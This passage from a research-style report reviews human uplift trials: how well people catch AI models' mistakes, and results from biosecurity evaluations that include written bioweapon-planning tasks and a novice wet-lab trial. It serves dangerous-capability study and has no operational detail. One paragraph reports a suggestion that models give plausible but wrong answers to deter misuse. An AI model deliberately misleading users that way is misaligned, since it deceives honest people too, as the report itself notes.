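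Testing the standalone model as well would help to tell these cases apart. But if the participants ask vaguer questions than the test's writers, the model may be less accurate for them than it was alone. The users' own knowledge matters too, since a technician might finish the repair without the model. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, include this knowledge in a formula for decisions with two options. If h is the chance that the person would be right alone, and a and b now apply only when the person and the model disagree, the chance of a right decision is

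$$hp + h(1-p)(1-b) + (1-h)pa$$

The first term covers cases where the person and the model are both right, the second covers those where the person rightly rejects the model's advice, and the third covers those where the person rightly accepts it. The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the model agrees with them.

Even when h is known from a trial's comparison group and p from testing the model alone, many combinations of a and b produce the same result. Suppose h is 0.5 and p is 0.8. One group accepts 55% of the right advice that contradicts them (a) and 20% of the wrong advice (b). Another group accepts 70% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Both decide correctly 70% of the time, although the second group is worse than random at choosing which advice to accept. If the model were right only half the time, the first group would still do better with it than alone,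 and the second would do worse.

Researchers could tell such groups apart by recording each person's answer before showing the model's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use such answers to distinguish losses caused by following the model too often or too seldom from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases. This method is much harder to use when a participant spends hours working with a model and forms opinions along the way.

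A short trial may also be a poor predictor of what the same people could do with more time. Dorner and colleagues prove that a checker's results under a lenient standard generally don't predict its results under a strict one. In their experiments with AI models as checkers, two checkers that did equally well at first could perform very differently as they became more selective.

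## How well people catch a model's mistakes in ordinary work

Experiments on exam questions, medical cases and programming give some idea of how well people filter a model's advice. A user may accept wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject right advice, which they call under-reliance. The user may also ask so poorly that the model never gives the right advice. For example, a householder who describes the wrong symptom may get ten instructions for the wrong fault, and checking them will not produce the right ones.

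A study needs suitable comparisons to tell these failures apart. Someone who copies every answer from a model does as well as the model. So if people see the same answers and do worse than the model alone, they must have rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. If they do worse than people with no model, wrong advice probably misled some of them. This reasoning fails when people write their own questions, because the model may then give different answers than it gave alone.

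### Right answers that never appear

*ChatBench*, which found that the gap between a strong and a weak model shrank once people used them, also shows where correct answers were lost. In its main study, 650 online workers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some after chatting with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also asked each model each of the 396 questions 50 times. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o scored higher than people alone but lower than GPT-4o alone.

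To find out why, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times but that someone using it got wrong. In 36% of the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer and the person submitted something else. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and never gave a clear answer in the other 43%. Llama gave the right answer in 23% of 116 such conversations.

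The participants' questions seem to explain much of this. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations, the first real message was not a close copy of the exam question. People often asked something related but different, or left out information that the problem needed. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentage is approximate. These participants had the full question and its answer options in front of them, whereas someone with a leaking washing machine has to work out what to ask.

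The participants' own wording sometimes helped. In some conversations, the person chose the right answer to a question that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o had supplied that answer in about half of these conversations. In the others, the person either corrected the model or guessed correctly.

In *ChatBench*, about half of the participants answered each question themselves before using the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. *ChatBench* includes the answers from before and after, along with the conversations, so it can separate all three failures, which few studies can.

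Medical studies have found similar losses. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomized study with about 1,300 participants, Bean and colleagues found that people using models did much worse than the models alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a report on a later trial, describes an experiment in which physicians using GPT-4 also did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. The researchers who ran that experiment suggested that the physicians had too little skill and practice in prompting, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they prompted badly or dismissed good answers.

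*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases, with software playing the patient. Each model's accuracy in an ordinary back-and-forth consultation was within six percentage points of its accuracy when given the complete case in a single prompt. Accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient described the case in a biased way. The simulation did not measure how often real patients do this.

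### Telling right answers from wrong ones

When the right answer appears, people still have to recognise it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

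One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, and the participants scored 59% or 60%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the participants' score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. The weak checker in the washing machine example had a d′ of about 1.0, close to that of the models' internal confidence.

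Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, the participant was right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The models were right on about half of these questions overall. These figures imply that participants accepted roughly 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, so they barely filtered out the errors. They did sense some of them, since the answers they rejected were wrong more often than average, but the answers they chose instead were usually wrong too.

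Most of these participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Experts checking work in their own field might do better, and a study of radiologists suggests that they do, up to a point.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

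| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a trial in which the AI made no mistakes would have found almost no difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time.

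People can also respond to doubtful advice by declining to answer, like the householder who gives up and calls a technician. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this response in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time.

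In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Other participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often, and those with AI were right 17% of the time, still well below the 33% for those without it. In a later experiment, reminding AI users of the money before every question raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI.

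This design isolates over-reliance because the advice was nearly always wrong, so following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. For the same reason, the experiments don't measure how often people reject good advice. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, an AI gave right answers to some reasoning questions and wrong answers to others, and participants could choose whether to consult it. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted it more than half the time, and that those who did adopted its wrong answers over 80% of the time.

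### Whether people add to a model or subtract from it

Individual experiments vary widely, so researchers have pooled them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

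When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments in the analysis used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own accuracy. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

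Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The birdwatchers gained more by rejecting incorrect advice than they lost by rejecting correct advice, while the hotel reviewers lost more than they gained.

Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative, and participants usually received a ready-made suggestion. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI with almost entirely new studies. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile of those working alone. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than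 the better of people alone or AI alone.

The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Where participants wrote their own prompts, poor prompts may also have affected the figure. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

People can gain a lot from a model even if they don't perform as well as it does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. On one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. This is a large uplift for people with some training, but comparing the two groups doesn't show how many of the model's right answers the students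 discarded. Results for qualified doctors are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one randomized study in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning and a later one that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks.

### The time that checking costs

Checking a model's work carefully takes time, and the best measurements of this come from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards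 they still believed it had saved 20%.

These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. The finished code looked about as good as the code they wrote without AI, so they seem to have caught most of the important mistakes.

Screen recordings show that the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Filtering took longer than that in total, because the researchers counted testing and prompting separately, and some attempts produced nothing usable. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes. The researchers also found four other likely contributors to the slowdown,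 including how well the developers already knew their projects. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the developers were too strict, because nobody recorded how much of the rejected code would have worked.

The slowdown has probably since disappeared. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to join or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

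Asking people how much they have gained is easier but less reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

### From honest users to other fields and motives

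Learning to distrust a bad adviser depends on finding out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a model. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record affected people's trust.

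Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a model with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Participants who never learned the correct answers followed the consistently wrong model 48% of the time, no less often than the consistently right one. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Acceptance rates measured in a field where mistakes soon become obvious may therefore understate how often people accept mistakes in a field where they surface late or not at all.

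*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. The developers in METR's trial had years of experience with their own code and could run it, so they are a poor guide to how someone would judge advice in an unfamiliar subject.

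Practice might close some of the gap, but the evidence is thin. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours with the main coding tool. An apparent speed-up of about 25% beyond 50 hours came from a single developer. It disappeared when a second developer corrected their reported experience and the researchers added that person's tasks.

Differences in motive are the hardest to allow for. Someone set on causing harm may care far more about the outcome than a student or an online worker earning ten cents an answer, and may spend much longer on the task. *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so studies that rely on them may understate what committed users achieve. But Marcoccia and colleagues' participants remained far too trusting even when mistakes cost them money, and the radiologists followed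 wrong suggestions in the work they do for a living. Stronger motivation may make people check more often without enabling them to recognise errors in a subject they don't understand.

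## What trials on written tasks found

Written tasks are the simplest way to include people in a dangerous capability test. Nobody has to handle anything hazardous, and graders can mark a person's answers with the same key as a model's, so it is easy to add the model working alone as a comparison.

### The first trials

In 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which people did written tasks about biological threats. RAND's 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two publicly available models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the plans written with a model had major flaws. The models also refused some requests, so RAND measured the models and their safeguards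 together.

OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had the internet alone. Half of its 100 participants had biology PhDs and the other half were students with some biology. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, PhDs with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than PhDs without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for the PhDs and 0.41 for the students. The PhDs might have gained more because they were better at catching GPT-4's mistakes, but none of the gains was statistically significant, so the pattern could easily be chance.

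Both trials used models far weaker than today's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes a later trial by Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Trials this small can detect only very large effects. With ten people in each group, even a rise from one success to five would not be statistically significant. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

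### Novices with models and novices without

Zhang and colleagues published a much broader trial in February 2026. They counted people as novices if they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, relying on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Ten participants had no STEM background, and most of these had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months, these ten answered questions from six test sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, and the researchers randomly decided who could use models.

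Time limits ran from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. Participants with access to models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of a right answer and not the chance of one. Starting from a 5% chance,

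$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4.16\approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx 0.18$$

which matches the reported rise from about 5% to just over 17%, allowing for rounding. The plain ratio of the two percentages, the U of Vaccaro and colleagues, is therefore about 3.5. The ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27%. On an easier test, where half of the unaided answers were right, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 50% to 81%.

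The gains on individual test sets were often large. On the VCT, the virology test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On a test about work with human pathogens, they averaged 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. Novices with models beat the experts on both tests, where the experts averaged about 22% and 31% respectively. The researchers had expert scores for four test sets, and novices with models beat the experts on all of them except molecular biology, where the experts averaged 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

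Novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, and experts had at most 30. The extra time did little for novices without models, who still got almost everything on the VCT wrong, but experts might have benefited more from it.

Models helped on seven of the eight test sets. Scale AI, which ran the trial with SecureBio, reports that the largest gaps appeared on longer and more complex tasks. On one programming task, the average score was 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them. On the longest task, however, a virology design exercise, people scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, which probably left the models with less to add. They had also accidentally left a required part of the task out of the instructions.

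### Worse than the model alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the test questions to standalone models. The last column divides the novices' score by the model's.

| Test set | Novices with models | Standalone model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

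On most test sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used models, so its score would have overstated what these novices could achieve with hours of access. The novices' scores rose on most test sets as a session went on, while the scores of people without models barely changed. Even so, the novices usually finished below the best model.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, showed the opposite pattern, but it is the weakest of the four comparisons. The researchers gave each of the 18 questions they used to only one participant. Some participants found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

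The novices may have lost points by asking the model poor questions, using a weaker model than the best one, or rejecting right answers. The formula of Berger and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the loss on molecular biology. Suppose the novices would have got 5% of these questions right alone, about the overall figure for people without models, and that the model was right 49.2% of the time for them too. To finish at 25.3%, they must have accepted between 43% and 49% of the model's right answers that differed from their own. If their questions or choice of model got them worse answers, they accepted a larger share.

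This range is narrow even though the formula allows any value for b, the share of wrong advice the novices accepted. Someone who almost never knows the answer will be wrong whether they accept a wrong suggestion or reject it. The final scores therefore contain almost no information about how well the novices caught errors, which is the half of filtering that would matter most to someone acting on the advice.

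Zhang and colleagues also report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. They give no figure for this, and people who deferred more may have differed in other ways, such as asking better questions. But the same arithmetic makes the result plausible. People who know very little lose a point whenever they reject a right answer, and catching a wrong answer gains them nothing unless they can replace it with the right one.

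Filtering still matters outside a test, where rejecting bad advice can prevent harm even if the user finds nothing better. But the finding shows that these novices filtered so poorly that they would probably have scored higher by doing less of it. A novice who trusted the model completely might match its score on a written test and still repeat all of its errors in a real attempt.

An AI model classified participants' written notes. Of the participants who used models, 83.1% mentioned verifying an answer at least once, but only 16.9% mentioned correcting a major error, whether their own or a model's. About half expressed doubt about which model to believe when comparing the models' answers. The notes are an imperfect record of checking, since people can check something without writing it down, or write that they checked after a very quick look.

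Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Access to models therefore improved calibration somewhat, but it also made participants more confident, and they rated their confidence at 90% or more on many answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using people's difficulty in spotting wrong answers as a defence. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and the researchers think plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which are easy to recognise. This defence would work best against users who cannot filter out wrong answers and least well against experts. It would also mislead honest students, who are no better at spotting a false answer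 than novices with bad intentions.

### How far the novice results reach

The results on the six question sets come from only ten people, though each answered many questions. Some participants had previously evaluated AI models or practised writing prompts, which could make them better than typical novices at using a model. At least one mentioned past laboratory work. Participants knew whether they had access to models, which may have affected how hard they tried.

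The researchers could not rule out that people in the comparison group secretly used AI, but considered it unlikely because most participants in the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good results. That pay arrangement also gave participants little reason to spend another hour checking an answer, so a more determined person might do better.

The models have changed more than anything else since these trials. Participants used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on these tests. That should raise the scores of people who defer to the model. The effect on people who check its answers is harder to predict, because they may become less careful as the advice improves.

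### Biologists with PhDs

Anthropic has run trials on people with much more training. In April 2026 it gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours each to write the same virology protocol that Claude Mythos Preview attempted as an agent. None of the biologists had expertise in biological weapons or in defence against them.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
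| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six other biologists who had only the internet, so the model provided uplift even to people with doctorates. But nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures.

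The results in the table are also noisy because the groups were so small. Biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than biologists with the older Opus 4.5 by a full critical failure. Part of that gap may be because people in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and the rest may be chance. The difference between 4.3 and 4.0 is therefore too small to interpret.

On the full marking scheme, the weakest of the agent's five protocols scored about as well as the median biologist's. On average, sixteen hours of work by someone with a PhD did not measurably improve on what the model could write alone, though the agent had extra tools, so the comparison is not entirely even. The best protocol produced with Mythos Preview had two critical failures and came from a biologist, but there were twelve biologists and only five agent runs. The averages can't show whether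 the biologists overlooked the remaining errors or noticed them but could not fix them.

An average of 4.3 critical failures is a long way from a working plan. It means that each of the 18 items went wrong about 24% of the time. If the failures were independent, the chance of a protocol with none would be

$$(1-0.24)^{18}\approx 0.7\%$$

Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. At an average of 1.8, the same calculation gives about 15% of protocols with no critical failures. It assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely. A biologist who understands the procedure well may get many items right, which would make flawless protocols more common, while an item that everyone gets wrong would make them rarer.

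### Help that users rate for themselves

In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists red-teamed Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Several independently concluded that the model helped most in the areas where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field. A virologist who asks about chemistry, for example, may get both good and bad advice and think all of it helped.

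Any study that asks users how useful a model was has a serious problem, because the people who accept wrong advice most often are also the least able to notice the harm it did. Their ratings may be highest where the model does the most damage. The median specialist rated the model 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and none gave it a 4.

In September, after similar exercises with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. This is the most direct statement about filtering in any of Anthropic's trials, but it summarises red-teamers' feedback and gives no measured rate, so it can't supply values for a and b.

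In a second trial in April, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Several outside experts graded the plans, which avoided the problem of self-rating. They judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Even the best plans had technical gaps that specialists could see. In some cases the first error was the participant's own unworkable idea, which the model elaborated on without questioning the premise and the participant did not correct.

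The specialists in the red-team exercise, by contrast, consistently arrived at largely feasible scenarios with the same model. Better filtering of the model's mistakes may not explain the difference, since Anthropic notes that experts can construct such scenarios anyway. The specialists also rated the feasibility of their own plans, while outsiders graded the biologists'.

### Teams that could not imagine working without it

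In September, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran a defensive exercise that allowed a closer look at what specialist knowledge adds. They paired each of five biologists, two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, with an expert in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It thought the specialists kept a small advantage because they could spot minor technical problems and suggest alternatives. For example, they noticed a design trade-off missing from the model's output.

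That advantage is filtering, and it was small here. But with two teams against three, one unusually good team could have reversed the result. Every team had a model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. MCNAIR's reviewers examined the Mythos 5.1 assessment and raised a related concern that its human-run evaluations as a whole may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three covering chemical weapons.

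Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model. In November, most participants in two larger groups said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The figures were 13 of 16 in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 14 of 16 in one about rare-earth elements, according to Anthropic's report, quoted by Mowshowitz. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

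Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one overall came from a team of specialists. These findings are consistent, because a model can save weeks of reading, analysis and writing on a plan that would not work. Participants can tell when a report is finished, but judging whether its plan is sound takes expertise that many of them lacked.

Their statements about what was impossible are also guesses, since none of them tried the task without the model. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, even after finishing the work. The graders' figure of 15 days is also an estimate, but it at least comes from people with no attachment to the reports.

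### What the mark on a written plan leaves out

A written plan can earn marks for knowledge that its author doesn't have. A householder, for example, can copy out a correct instruction for reseating a hose without knowing which hose it means. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were about 38 words longer than answers written without, contained more step-by-step lists, and were slightly less clear. The researchers concluded that the answers written with models often included text that a model had written. When participants can copy, a grader may be marking the model's words, and the trial starts to resemble an output-graded test.

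Carrying out the plan is a further obstacle. Anthropic stresses that even if its virology protocol scored full marks, a large gap would remain between the protocol and a successful result, because the work is difficult for experts too. The marks do not measure tacit knowledge or whether someone would recognise that a step had gone wrong. Scale AI likewise notes that participants would still have had to act on what they learned.

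Grading on paper can also make a plan look worse than it is. A critical failure in a written plan is final, but someone carrying out the plan might run into the problem and correct it. Skilled people may also lose marks for leaving out steps they would take from habit. How much these omissions matter depends on how easy mistakes are to see during the work and whether the person can interpret what they see.

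Graders can check only for failures that the marking scheme's writers thought of, so a protocol with none of the 18 might still fail for another reason. Experts also score feasibility by judging plans that nobody will test. In the crop exercise, graders could not tell specialists from generalists. The teams may have been equally good, or their reports may have differed in ways that would have shown only if someone had tried the plans.

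## What happened when novices worked in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting biology tasks in a lab, half of them with help from AI models. Hong and colleagues ran the trial for Active Site, a nonprofit research group, and published it in February 2026. Assessors tested what participants had physically made or measured, so participants could not get marks by copying a model's answer.

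### Eight weeks with little guidance

In the trial, people counted as novices if they had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and AI models, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

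The five tasks were a warm-up, three core tasks and a measurement exercise. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no technical instruction, so they had to work out what to do and choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

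The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that screen for hazardous requests. The researchers blocked the other group's access to AI tools, including the summaries in search engines. Four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

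Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but so few finished that it can't rule out an effect. With three more finishers, the model group would have gone from trailing to leading by nearly 40%. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, likewise notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

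The researchers recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, a rise in the completion rate from about 19% to 40%. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, meaning a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to about 17%, more than a quarter of the time.

### The wrong task improved

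The planning figures came from pilot simulations, and they were wrong in an interesting way.

| Task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 59% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 19% | 40% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers expected models to help most with assembling DNA, part of which people can do on a computer. They expected models to help least with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Instead, the gain was largest for growing cells, and there was none for DNA assembly.

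The gain in growing cells was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. These results are the trial's best evidence of uplift on a single task. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one result would appear significant by chance.

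Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They chose this analysis after the trial. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with a model, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15 to 52. They put the chance that models help at all at about 86%.

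People with models also got further. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the final one of assembling DNA, a larger share of the model group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through. To account for this, the researchers also analyzed how far each person got, and estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

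Part of that lead came from more people with models beginning each task. The lead could matter outside a trial, where someone who has done most of a task may finish it given more time, but it may not matter much if nearly everyone fails at the last step.

### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised many people who knew the field. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the results, each respondent predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

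| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between the other two groups. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups are uncertain.

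The typical forecaster expected models to more than double novices' success, and nothing like that happened.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered the survey again, now knowing the result. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected that if someone repeated the trial, only 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

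Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the experiment in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

### Bad answers or bad questions

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and the novices' results. Novices may have been unable to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, or they may have been unable to get good answers from the models.

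The DNA task gives some support to the first explanation. The models often recommended the wrong materials for it. People who had models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people who didn't have them, but by the researchers' count they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks' difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. The participants with models may have become less inclined to accept advice without getting any better at telling good advice from bad, a distinction made in signal detection theory.

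Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. If so, the results depend on tacit knowledge as well as on how well novices catch a model's mistakes.

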